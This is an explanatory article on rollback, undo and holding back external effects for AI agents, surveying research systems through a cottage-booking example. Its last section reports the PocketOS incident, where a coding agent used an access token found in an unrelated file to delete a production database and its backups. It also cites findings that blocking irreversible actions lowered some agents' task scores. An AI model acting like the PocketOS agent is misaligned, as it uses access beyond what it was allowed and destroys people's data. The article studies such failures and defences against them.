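| Full system | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
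| Repeated attempts without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

All of these runs used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so the differences between the rows matter more than the scores. On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. Without it, each new attempt started from the state the last failed attempt had left.

The size of that gain is uncertain. There were only 13 problems, and the full system's score ranged from 33.3% to 69.2% across five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The table shows the best of these scores, but even the worst was above 23.1%, so undo probably helps.

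Undo made no difference to the score on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, the agent could clear the fault by restarting the failing program, and a failed restart leaves little to undo. The scoring also misses some of the benefit. *Incident-Arena* (2026) explains that AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench counts it if the alert clears. Neither rule detects a wrong setting that will cause trouble later, which is the kind of damage an undo would remove. STRATUS's own severity measure can miss it too. If a repair stopped the alerts but lost every fifth booking, the measured severity would fall and STRATUS would keep the repair.

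On AIOpsLab, STRATUS took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the next best agent using the same model. It retried at least once in over 80% of problems and five or more times in over 30%. That's acceptable on a test system, but on the cottage site, paying customers would be exposed to more than thirteen minutes of experiments, some of which would make the outage worse before STRATUS reversed them.

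### Planarian: snapshots at home, compensation elsewhere

STRATUS relies on Kubernetes to restore an earlier state on request, which many remote services can't do. *Planarian* takes snapshots of the agent's own files and running programs. For remote services, it sends each of the agent's requests through a proxy, a program in the middle that records how to compensate for the request.

The prototype's proxy works with databases. It turns one statement from the agent into a transaction with three parts:

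```
begin
  save the rows that the statement will change
  run the agent's statement
  record the keys of the rows it changed or added
commit
```

To compensate, the proxy puts back the saved rows and deletes the added ones. Because the three parts are in one transaction, the database can't make the change without also saving what the proxy needs to reverse it. The transaction lasts only as long as its statements take to run, so it doesn't hold locks while the model runs. The proxy rejects requests it can't compensate for.

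A rollback has to make the two sides consistent again. The system first stops the agent's local programs so that none of them can act on a half-restored environment. It then runs the compensations from newest to oldest, restores the files, and restarts the programs from the snapshot. It keeps the conversation as it was and adds a note that a rollback has taken place.

All this takes little time because snapshots happen while the agent is waiting for the model and record only what has changed. In replays of recorded tool calls, *Planarian* added about 1% to the time for system administration tasks, under 3% for software operations tasks, and 3% for tasks that changed a remote database. Taking a full snapshot each time added 20% for system administration tasks and 59% for software operations tasks.

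The largest benefit was in a Mario platform game, where an agent that could return to earlier states scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as one that couldn't. In both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. The gain was probably larger in Mario because the agent loses more progress when it dies there, and a rollback lets it resume just before the mistake. Retrying didn't account for all of the gain. Agents that took snapshots but couldn't return to them also scored somewhat better, perhaps because the pauses changed the game's timing.

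These games have no later writers, but for remote services *Planarian* has to assume that nobody else affects the part of the service that the agent reads or changes. That assumption is reasonable for an agent with a private database, but the cottage company's customers violate it every few minutes.

Refusing requests that can't be undone can also make agents worse at their tasks, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *POLAR*, using simulated customer service. Before each change, their system looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it, gives the sequence the score of its least reversible step, and blocks the change if that score is below 0.8. This improved the results of four of the six models on airline tasks, but it helped in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type, and stronger models often did worse. On retail tasks, the average score of gpt-oss-120B fell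 from 0.455 to 0.213. The task scores don't include harm avoided, so they don't show whether the refusals were worthwhile overall. POLAR also doesn't try out the undo sequence, so it may not work.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Few researchers have checked whether a rollback restores everything. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks and call rollback "the rarest capability". The experiments by Waghmare and Sufi are small, but they test rollback directly. They start from five classes of action:

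| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent. |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly. |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost. |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it. |

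An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone's help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log that the agent can read but can't restore from meets only the first condition. The live migration stops meeting the third condition at 10:04, when a customer books under the new layout.

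Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents use, putting 333 in R0. Of the other 203, they put only 31 in R1, the restorable class, and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed those 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only one stayed in R1, and about half moved to R2. The review wasn't independent, and some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might be watching. Still, the result suggests that people should be slow to call an action restorable.

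Next they ran some of the tools, undid the results and compared the states. In one test, the agent created a SQLite table with automatically numbered rows. SQLite keeps the counters for such tables in a separate table, which it creates along with the first such table. Dropping the new table left an empty counter table behind, so the undo didn't fully restore the database, though the difference is harmless in most cases.

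The researchers found a worse problem with Git, the system that most programmers use to record versions of their code. Each recorded version is a commit, and the usual way to undo the latest one is a soft reset, which moves the branch back and leaves the files alone. In ordinary cases this restored everything that the researchers measured. But when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the soft reset restored the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but not the markers that showed a merge in progress. If somebody then committed again, Git would record an ordinary change with no sign that the other branch was part of it, much as a chessboard doesn't show that the king has moved away and come back.

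Whether an agent can undo an action sometimes depends on software it doesn't control. In tests that closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a simple form returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Any single reversibility class for "close tab" would be wrong in some of these cases.

Each database and Git test used two small examples, and a second run gave the same results. The tests prove that these failures happen but can't show how often agents run into them.

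### Later writers

The most serious failure was also the hardest to notice. The agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the agent then undid its work by dropping the table, which deleted the row too. The database now matched its original state, so a check against the snapshot would have passed. A proper check has to confirm both that the agent's change is gone and that everybody else's work is still there.

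In Git, a rollback can even undo a later writer's work instead of the agent's. An agent made a commit, and a colleague made another on top of it. The instruction to go back one commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk, but the branch no longer included it.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. The first restores the whole file from a snapshot. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

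| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Somebody edited another paragraph | Erases their edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Somebody edited the same line | Erases their edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

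Restoring the whole file always removes the agent's edit, but it also loses work whenever another writer has edited the file since. The cautious rule never loses work, but any later edit blocks the rollback, even one in an unrelated paragraph. The merge did at least as well as the cautious rule in every case. A person should still resolve overlapping edits, and like a database merge, it can go wrong without reporting a conflict. For example, if the agent renamed a function and a colleague then used the new name in another paragraph, removing the agent's edit would break the colleague's code.

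For a single value in a database, there is a neat equivalent. Suppose the agent has changed the price of Rose Cottage from £90 to £80 and now wants to undo that:

```
update cottages set price = 90
where name = 'Rose Cottage' and price = 80
```

If the owner has since changed the price to £95, no row matches and the £95 stays. In the tests, this method restored the agent's row when somebody had edited a different row, and did nothing when somebody had edited the same one. The check and the write have to be a single statement, as they are here. The method can still go wrong if the owner approved of the £80 and saved it again, because the database can't distinguish the owner's £80 from the agent's. A version number that increases with every save would fix that.

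In the tests, each writer always finished before the next began, so a rollback that checks a file and restores it in two separate steps could do worse in real use.

### The bookings again

This time the agent works on the live database. At 10:00 it takes a snapshot, runs the migration and commits. At 10:04 a customer books Rose Cottage for the second week of August, and the site stores the booking in the new layout. By 10:10 the agent has seen that the page of free weeks takes twenty seconds to load whenever several people search at once, which the trial on the copy could not have revealed. The agent decides to roll back the migration.

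If the agent restores the 10:00 snapshot, it loses the 10:04 booking. The site then offers the week to somebody else, even though the first customer has a confirmation in their inbox. When the agent worked on a copy, the same booking was missing from the copy but safe in the live database, so at worst the agent had to repeat its work.

A rule to restore only if nothing has changed would protect the booking by blocking the rollback. That's sensible for a text file, which can wait for a person to look at it. Here, customers would be stuck with a page that takes twenty seconds to load until somebody stepped in, and on a busy evening a new booking would nearly always block the rollback.

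An undo log of the agent's changes would restore the old rows but leave out the 10:04 booking, because the customer made it. The company needs a reverse script that converts every current booking back to the old layout, including those made since 10:00. This works as long as the old layout can store everything the new one allows. Suppose the old layout stores a week number, and the new one stores arrival and departure dates. The Rose Cottage booking converts back without loss. But if the site has started to accept shorter stays, the old layout can't store a four-night booking made at 10:07, and the company will have to call the customer and offer something else.

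The agent should therefore write the reverse script before 10:00 and test it on a copy by running the migration, adding some bookings, and then running the reverse script. A test with only the original bookings would miss the four-night stay.

The company could also arrange the migration so that there is little to restore. The agent would build the new tables next to the old ones, and the site would save each booking in both, in a single transaction. The agent would start the trial by switching the booking page to the new tables and end it by switching the page back. The 10:04 booking would already be in the old table. This takes more work than running one script because somebody has to change the site's code. Every booking also needs an extra write, and the site can't accept four-night stays until the company has decided to keep the new layout.

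## External effects that cannot be taken back

The cottage company keeps every booking in both sets of tables, so it can end its trial by switching one page back. But switching back won't recall the confirmation emails the site has sent or refund the deposits it has taken during the trial.

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, in systems that had to survive crashes. Programs in these systems periodically save their state and restart from the last saved state after a crash. As Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), if a program returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must go back too, or it will hold a message that the sender has no record of sending. That can force a third program back, and in the worst case every program restarts from the beginning. Rollback can't undo effects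 outside the system, such as a character already printed or money already handed out by a cash machine.

Because external effects cannot be taken back, a system that may roll back must not release output until the state that produced it is certain to be recoverable. This requirement is known as the *output commit problem*. For example, a bank should safely record a withdrawal before the cash machine dispenses the notes.

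The simplest way to meet this requirement is to save a record of every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, before anyone outside can see its consequences. After a crash, the program replays the recorded events and arrives at the same state. However, programs must repeatedly wait for storage. In 1985 Strom and Yemini described optimistic recovery, in which programs keep working while the system saves the records in the background and tracks which events led to which messages. Under the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message may leave the system once the records of everything that caused it are in safe storage.

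External effects are harder to handle when an agent is trying out a plan than when a system is recovering from a crash. After a crash, the system tries to return to the state that produced the output, and a good log makes that possible. An agent trying out a plan will deliberately abandon the resulting state if the plan turns out badly. If it has already sent a refund under that plan, a log can't make the refund consistent with the plan it chooses instead. For a hypothetical change, the rule therefore means releasing no external output until the agent commits.

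### What the rule does to a copy and to a live trial

Suppose a burst pipe closes Rose Cottage for a week in August. The agent can refund the guests £400 or offer them Ivy Cottage, and is trying to find out which works better.

If the agent works on a copy, somebody has to decide what happens when the copy tries to contact the card company. Cutting the connection is safe, but the refund code will get an error and may stop halfway, so the agent sees a failure that wouldn't happen on the live system. A stand-in for the card company lets the code finish, but it gives only the answers that somebody programmed into it. If it accepts every refund, the agent won't learn from the trial that this guest's card has expired.

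An agent working on the live system can either hold the refund back without testing it, or issue it and accept that the money is gone. The same applies to the offer of Ivy Cottage. Once the guests have accepted, the company has made a promise, and it can't treat their answer as a test result and switch to the refund because that plan scored better.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Payment services have a standard protection against repeated requests. The program attaches a unique reference number to each payment, and if a second request arrives with the same number, the service returns the first result without paying again. This works for an ordinary program that saved the number before crashing, because it will send the same request after it restarts.

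An AI agent restored to an earlier checkpoint writes its requests anew. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. It makes up a reference number and pays. Then it crashes, and the surrounding software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The restored agent has no memory of paying, so it pays again under a new number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob receives $1,000. Setting the model to be as predictable as possible doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the graphics chips can still change its text.

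The researchers tested this with Claude Code running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

The zero is less informative than it looks, because an agent that never goes back has little reason to pay again. The experiment also used only one model and a bank that checked only the number. But ten out of ten is enough to show that a reference number gives no protection when the model invents it after the checkpoint. Ordinary software could instead derive the number from the booking, so that every attempt at "refund for booking 4127" carries the same one. Somebody would have to set this up for each kind of payment, and the bank would still need a rule for retries with the same number but a different amount.

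Whether a restored agent repeats a finished step depends on its framework, the toolkit used to build it. Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume*. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a run wouldn't repeat completed work, but in the tests it did. LangGraph did not repeat recorded work after a pause for a person's input, but it did after a crash. The makers of LlamaIndex Workflows disclose that it repeats some steps and tell developers to make those steps safe to repeat. This advice is reasonable for ordinary code, but it assumes that the second request will match the first.

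Most of Khan's tests involved no language model, so the frameworks caused those repeats. A double payment happens only if the framework repeats the step and the model changes the request enough for the bank to miss the repetition. Users do encounter these problems. Zheng, Yang and colleagues found reports of problems with repeated actions or rollbacks in 12 frameworks, including emails sent again and customers charged more than once.

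The proposed remedy, ACRFence, uses a program between the agent and its tools to log irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log by its purpose, such as the payee and the amount, and ignores differences in details such as reference numbers and times. If the new request means the same as an old one, the agent gets the recorded answer and no second payment happens. If it means something different, ACRFence blocks it, shows the agent what it did before, and requires it to explicitly declare a new branch before a second payment can happen. A restore can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used, and the log is meant to catch that too.

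The paper tests the problem but doesn't implement the remedy, so it is unknown how often the comparing model would make mistakes. Suppose the pipe closes Rose Cottage for two weeks, and one guest had booked both weeks at £400 each. The agent refunds the first week, goes back to a checkpoint, and then refunds the second. The payee and the amount are the same, so ACRFence might return the first receipt, and the guest would never get the other £400.

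Returning recorded answers also limits what an agent can learn by going back. The log contains the guests' reply to the offer of Ivy Cottage, but not how they would reply to the same offer with £50 off. To find that out, the agent has to declare a branch and send a real message.

### Holding effects back until the task is finished

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies the output commit rule to everything an agent does for a task. The system intercepts the agent's tool calls. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read to see its own work. Emails, payments and other requests to outside services go into an outbox. Each entry includes the destination, the contents, the information those contents came from, the agent's permission to send them, and a key that prevents duplicate sending.

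When the agent has finished, Cordon decides whether to commit the whole task. It requires three things:

```
commit(task) requires:
    the task satisfies the user's intent, the agent's authority
        and the policy, as they stand now
    every external effect is still in the outbox
    every local change can still be undone
```

If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards both. If a crash interrupts the release, it may be unclear whether a message was sent. Cordon resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the case for someone to resolve.

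Waiting until the end lets Cordon catch problems that no single step reveals. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and writes a message to the team. The agent needs to read the logs and tell the team, but the message may now contain information from the key, perhaps in a form that a search for the key's exact text would miss. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the message back through the summary to the logs and block it before it is sent.

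The researchers tested this on 45 risky workflows, made by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon stopped it in all 45, while the existing defences stopped it in 14, missed it in 26, and detected it in the other five only after it had happened.

This comparison favours Cordon, because its designers built the workflows and wrote their own versions of the existing defences, and because many of the risks become visible only across several steps, which is what Cordon checks. The result is convincing evidence that the outbox works as intended, but weaker evidence of how Cordon handles harmful plans that its rules don't describe. Cordon doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work, since agents did as well with it as without it on parts of two standard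 benchmarks. When somebody had to approve the risky actions and always did, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

An agent can't test a hypothetical change whose outcome depends on the reply to a message still in its outbox. While the offer of Ivy Cottage waits there, the agent can't find out whether the guests would accept. It could prepare a plan for each combination of answers, but the number of plans grows quickly. If the burst pipe affects five bookings and each guest can say yes or no, there are 32 combinations.

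The company could instead split the task in two. The first part would end by sending the questions, and the second would begin once the answers had arrived. The company couldn't take the questions back, so it should send only ones it will be happy to have asked whatever it decides later. "Would you consider Ivy Cottage?" is safer than a firm offer. This also works for some payments, because many card companies will reserve an amount on a card without taking it, which shows whether the card works.

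Messages can also go out of date while they wait in the outbox. An email written at 10:02 and released at 10:20 may offer Ivy Cottage even though somebody else booked it at 10:15. Zheng, Long and colleagues point out that an agent may have old information even if nobody changes the data after the agent reads it, for example because it read from a database replica that lags behind the original. Cordon's final check covers intent, authority and policy, so the company would need to add a check that the cottage is still free.

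Cordon is also little help with the live migration, because the booking site sends the emails in that trial when customers book, and the agent never calls a tool to send them. To stop those emails, Cordon would have to keep the migration in the shadow copy, where no customers would use it.

### Keeping a record that rollback can't erase

Sometimes an agent wants to return to an earlier state after its actions have already had an effect outside the system. Zheng, Song and colleagues give the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the money, saves a checkpoint and gets the school's approval for one purchase. It then chooses supplier R and authorises the payment. Afterwards it restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, and tries to merge that branch into its current work.

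The restored workspace contains neither the approval nor the payment. If the software relies only on the workspace, it may ask the school for the same approval again, or let the agent buy from L although it has already authorised the payment to R.

Their solution is a record that the agent can't alter and that a restore leaves intact. Before allowing a fork, restore or merge, the software uses the record to work out which actions are still allowed. In this example, the agent can reuse the approval but can't pay L, because it has already paid R.

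The software has to store which action each call refers to, because a list of calls and approvals isn't enough. After the restore, the agent's plan again includes a step called "approve purchase". This may be the purchase the school has already approved or a new one, and the text of the step is the same either way. The paper proves that two records can contain the same calls, actions and approvals but link them differently, and so require opposite decisions.

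This result exposes a weakness in ACRFence, whose comparing model has to guess those links from the requests, as with the guest who is owed two refunds of £400. A record that ties each refund to a booking would make guessing unnecessary. Ding and colleagues recommend also linking each external effect to the information that justified it. If the company later discovers that it had the wrong closing dates for Rose Cottage, it can list the refunds and emails that relied on them and compensate for only those.

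The checker must also make sure that the agent can still finish. Preventing forbidden actions isn't sufficient, because a system can obey every rule and still get stuck. The paper illustrates this with two ways to release new software, both of which have to remain available:

```
normal release:      approve, deploy
emergency release:   deploy, report
```

The policy allows both sequences but forbids approving a release after deploying it. Each plan is fine by itself. The checker starts with both sequences and checks what could happen after each step. If deployment comes first, the normal release could finish only with a late approval, which the policy forbids, so the checker removes that sequence. That leaves no way to carry out an emergency release, which also has to remain possible, so the checker removes the other sequence. With no sequence left, it rejects the combined plan.

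In general, the checker lists every permitted way to finish and keeps removing those that could leave a required result unreachable, until the list stops changing. The final list contains every safe way to continue, and if it is empty, the checker returns a proof that no safe way exists. Zheng, Song and colleagues verified the core of this method with a computer proof checker. In their tests, the method took at most 53 milliseconds to accept a plan with up to 128 possible results. The time can grow steeply when many steps may happen in any order, because the checker has to list the orders.

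The guarantee depends on a complete record, so every call has to pass through the trusted software, and someone has to write down the policy and the possible steps in advance. For the burst pipe, the policy might be that each affected booking gets a refund or a move, but not both. If the agent came up with a third option, such as half a refund and a free weekend, someone would have to add it to the model first.

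The record can also differ from what happened outside. If the software records a payment before sending it, a crash in between leaves a record of a payment that never took place, and if it sends the payment first, a crash can leave the payment unrecorded. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested both orders across several kinds of workflow and found that neither reliably prevents the mismatch. Preventing it requires the service to either report what it has done or accept a repeated request without acting twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which compares ACRFence, Cordon and this checker, likewise concludes that all three still depend on how the service treats effects that have left the agent's system.

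A record of the first order can prevent the agent from ordering a second laptop, but it can't show what the second order would have led to. After paying seller R, the agent can restore its checkpoint and compare seller L's prices, but it can't find out whether L would have delivered on time without placing a real order.

### Predicting the effect

An agent usually cannot copy or roll back somebody else's website. One option is to explore only on test sites that allow both. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), agents ran a tree search on imitation shops, forums and classified-ad sites, trying up to five actions from each page while a model scored the results.

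To return to an earlier page, the software resets the whole test site and repeats the clicks that led there, because the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed into a form. On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on these sites, the search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

An agent can't reset a real online shop between clicks, so any order it placed during the search would be real. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking actions that are hard to undo, or using a model to predict their effects.

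In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested WebDreamer, a system that predicts the effects of several actions before performing one. A language model proposes actions and drops the irrelevant ones. A model then describes in a sentence or two how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o scores each predicted result as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong, and WebDreamer averages several scores for each. The agent performs only the action with the highest average, looks at the real page, and starts again.

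The table shows the percentage of tasks agents completed. Dreamer-7B is a version of the small model Qwen2-VL-7B that the researchers trained on 3.1 million examples of how web pages change after an action.

| Method | VisualWebArena (test sites) | Online-Mind2Web (real sites) | Mind2Web-Live (real sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | 26.2 | not possible | not possible |
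| WebDreamer, predictions by GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, predictions by Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer, predictions by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |

On the test sites, GPT-4o's predictions gave about 70% of the improvement that tree search did. A shopping task took an average of 179 seconds with WebDreamer, 786 with tree search, and 88 with an agent that didn't look ahead. Asking a model to rank the actions without imagining their results helped only a little, so the predictions themselves contributed to the gain.

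Bad predictions can be useless, however. On two of the three benchmarks, agents that looked ahead with the untrained small model did no better than agents that didn't look ahead. When WebDreamer with GPT-4o simulated two or three steps, it succeeded less often than with one, though still more often than an agent that didn't look ahead. The model tended to predict helpful next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every path started to look reasonable. Today's models would probably do better than GPT-4o, but an error in the first predicted page will still affect every later prediction.

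These figures don't directly measure how accurate the predictions are. An agent may choose the right link even if it imagined half the page wrongly, and it corrects its picture of the page once it sees the real one. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *WebSynthesis* that such planning depends heavily on realistic predictions, which makes it unreliable for steering an agent on live sites. They instead use an imagined web to produce training examples. Predictions can be good enough for this even if not every one is reliable. An agent trained on about 4,000 of these examples completed 20.2% of its test tasks within three attempts, slightly more than the 18.7% for one trained on 7,400 examples from real interaction.

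An imagined site can also go wrong in ways that a real copy wouldn't. To keep its predictions consistent, their system stores each imagined page under its web address and reuses it whenever the search reaches that address again. This works for a page of opening hours, which a booking doesn't change, but the cottage company's page of free weeks has the same address before and after a booking. If the agent imagined booking Ivy Cottage and then returned to that page, the page would still list the week as free.

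Prediction works best for events that are much the same on every website, such as what happens after somebody presses "Place order". It can help an agent recognise that an action has an external effect, and both ACRFence and Cordon depend on recognising this correctly. Prediction is much less reliable when the result depends on facts that the model doesn't have. The guests may turn down Ivy Cottage because the grandmother can't manage its stairs, and the refund's success depends on the card company's records. The model will produce a plausible reply even without these facts. The agent can use the predicted reply to decide whether the offer is worth sending, but it shouldn't cancel the refund until the guests themselves have answered.

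## State that leaks between the what-if and the live system

A refund crosses the boundary between the what-if and the live system because somebody sends it. State can also cross by accident, through a disk, a counter or a password that both sides use. The cottage company can't hold back this kind of leak, as it would a refund, until it notices it.

Computer scientists first studied such leaks as a problem of secrecy. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing a customer's private data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file or send it in a message. Less obviously, it could encode the data in the bill for its services, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can detect as a slowdown. Lampson proposed listing every route and blocking each one, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously find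 them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

An agent testing a migration usually isn't trying to leak anything, so the company can worry less about exotic leaks. Most of Lampson's examples use storage that both sides can reach, which is also a sensible place to look for accidental leaks.

### Outward, inward and sideways

An outward leak carries traces of the what-if into the live system. An inward leak brings live secrets, credentials or fresh data into the what-if. In a sideways leak, one branch affects another. Here are some common routes, with the way of working that is more exposed to each:

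| Route | Example at the cottage company | Direction | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | The copy uses the live site's photo folder, and cleaning up the copy deletes real photos. | Outward | Copying |
| Access tokens | The copy's settings include the live payment key, and a test booking charges a real card. | Inward, then outward | Copying |
| Caches | The live site's cache saves a page during the trial and still shows it after the rollback. | Outward | Rollback |
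| Counters | A trial booking uses up a booking number. | Outward | Rollback |
| Quotas | Ten copies use up the hourly allowance of a map service, so the later copies fail and so does the live site. | Outward and sideways | Copying |
| Clocks | A copied server reaches midnight and emails tomorrow's guests their door codes. | Outward | Copying |
| Logs | Errors from the trial stay in the log, and the next day another agent tries to repair them. | Outward | Rollback |

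Overall, outward leaks are more likely when an agent tries a change on the live state and rolls it back than when it works on a copy. A copy leaks outward only through connections someone has left open. A trial on the live state writes to the real queue, cache and log from the start, and the rollback has to clean up every trace.

Copying is more exposed to inward leaks of secrets than working on the live state, because it puts them in a second place that may have weaker protection. Copying a running program can also expose secrets that were never on disk. According to *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper on small virtual machines, a snapshot writes data in memory to storage, including cryptographic keys that a programmer wanted to control carefully. Working on the live state has the same weakness if it takes a memory snapshot for rollback.

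Data that changes during a test causes a different problem. If a copy made at 10:00 gets its prices from the live site, a test at 10:07 combines old bookings with new prices, and the agent may be unable to reproduce the result. A live trial is more exposed to outside changes than a copy is. If the company sends out a newsletter at 10:05 and traffic doubles, the agent may blame the migration for a slowdown caused by the extra traffic.

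Sideways leaks mostly affect copies, because agents run copies in parallel, while live trials usually run one at a time. BranchFS gives each branch its own files, but branches can still affect each other if they share a database. Replit, whose agent builds apps for its users, used to copy an app's database address and password whenever somebody forked the app. The original, the fork and their published versions then all used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on June 8, 2026. The hosting company Railway now offers forkable virtual machines for agents, and its *Changelog #0308* (2026) mentions that users can connect them to their existing databases. Two forks connected to the same database would share its bookings, even though their files were separate.

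Copies can also interfere with each other because they are too alike. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* explains that cloning a program's memory can make the clones produce the same supposedly unique identifiers. If two clones of the booking server give different guests the same reference and save to a shared folder, one booking may overwrite the other.

A stricter approach is to share something only after showing that sharing it is safe. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, keeps all writable state that matters to a task private to one environment. The shared software excludes any part of an application that hasn't been shown to meet this condition. This makes the environments take more resources to run but doesn't weaken their separation.

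### Two rollbacks that leave a trace

PostgreSQL can number new rows from a counter called a sequence. Suppose the agent makes a trial booking inside a transaction, and the booking gets number 4128. Rolling the transaction back removes the booking but doesn't reset the sequence, so the next customer's booking gets 4129.

According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, the database doesn't reclaim the number because that would make other transactions wait. If it did, a customer who booked during the trial would have to wait until the trial ended and it was clear whether 4128 was free.

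The gap is harmless unless somebody expects the numbers to be consecutive, as an accountant checking invoices might. The command `setval`, which sets the counter directly, is more dangerous. It affects other transactions immediately, and a rollback doesn't undo it. If the agent's script sets the live counter back to 1 and the agent then rolls back the transaction, the site will start numbering new bookings from the beginning, and the database will reject them because old bookings already have those numbers.

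Conversely, if the database crashes before the transaction commits, the counter may return to its old value and issue 4128 again. Under the output commit rule, the company should wait for the commit before it emails a booking number.

Processors also leave traces when they undo their work. The next instruction sometimes depends on a value from memory, which may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. Instead of waiting, the processor saves a checkpoint of its registers, the small stores it calculates with, then guesses the next instruction and continues. If the guess was wrong, it restores the registers and follows the correct path. The program gets the same results as if the processor had waited, so designers assumed that wrong guesses didn't affect security.

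*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that restoring a processor's registers doesn't undo everything it did while following a wrongly predicted path. The abandoned instructions may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and that data can remain there. Another program can then time its own reads to infer which data those instructions used. If that depends on a secret, the timing can reveal the secret. The researchers confirmed the weakness in Intel and AMD processors and in ARM-based phone processors.

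The processor had restored everything its designers listed, but they hadn't listed how long a later read would take. Hardware researchers now specify what an observer can see before they call a design secure. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) defines one kind of observer that learns which memory addresses a program uses and another that also learns the values it loads. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only measure a program's running time from those who can probe hardware they share with it or watch it continuously. A design that is secure against the first kind of attacker can still leak to the others.

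The same goes for any rollback. Whether it is complete depends on a list of *observables*, the things that somebody could check afterwards:

```
a rollback is complete for a list of observables if,
for each observable on the list:
    its value after the rollback
    = its value if the what-if had never happened
```

A rollback is complete if everything on a chosen list is as it would have been without the trial. Comparing with the state before the trial would be wrong, because that state lacks the bookings customers made in the meantime. Undoing a trial booking is a complete rollback if the list contains only the rows in the bookings table, but not if it also contains the next booking number. If the list includes the exact loading time of every page, hardly any rollback will be complete, because the trial changes what is in the caches.

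The company only needs to list what customers, accountants and other programs will act on. It should write the list before the trial, because afterwards it would be tempted to leave out anything that wasn't restored.

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, caused a much cruder leak on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a long-lived copy of the service used for testing.

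*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent that ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single delete command. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

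Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost, partly because Crane published his before the recovery. When he published it, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. The payment company Stripe was still billing PocketOS's newer clients, whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Techzine likewise reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months.

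Railway later recovered the deleted data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as confirming this, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery came 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. By then, more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently full. PocketOS therefore seems to have lost access to months of data for a weekend, but not permanently. The evidence that every record came back is mainly Railway's own account.

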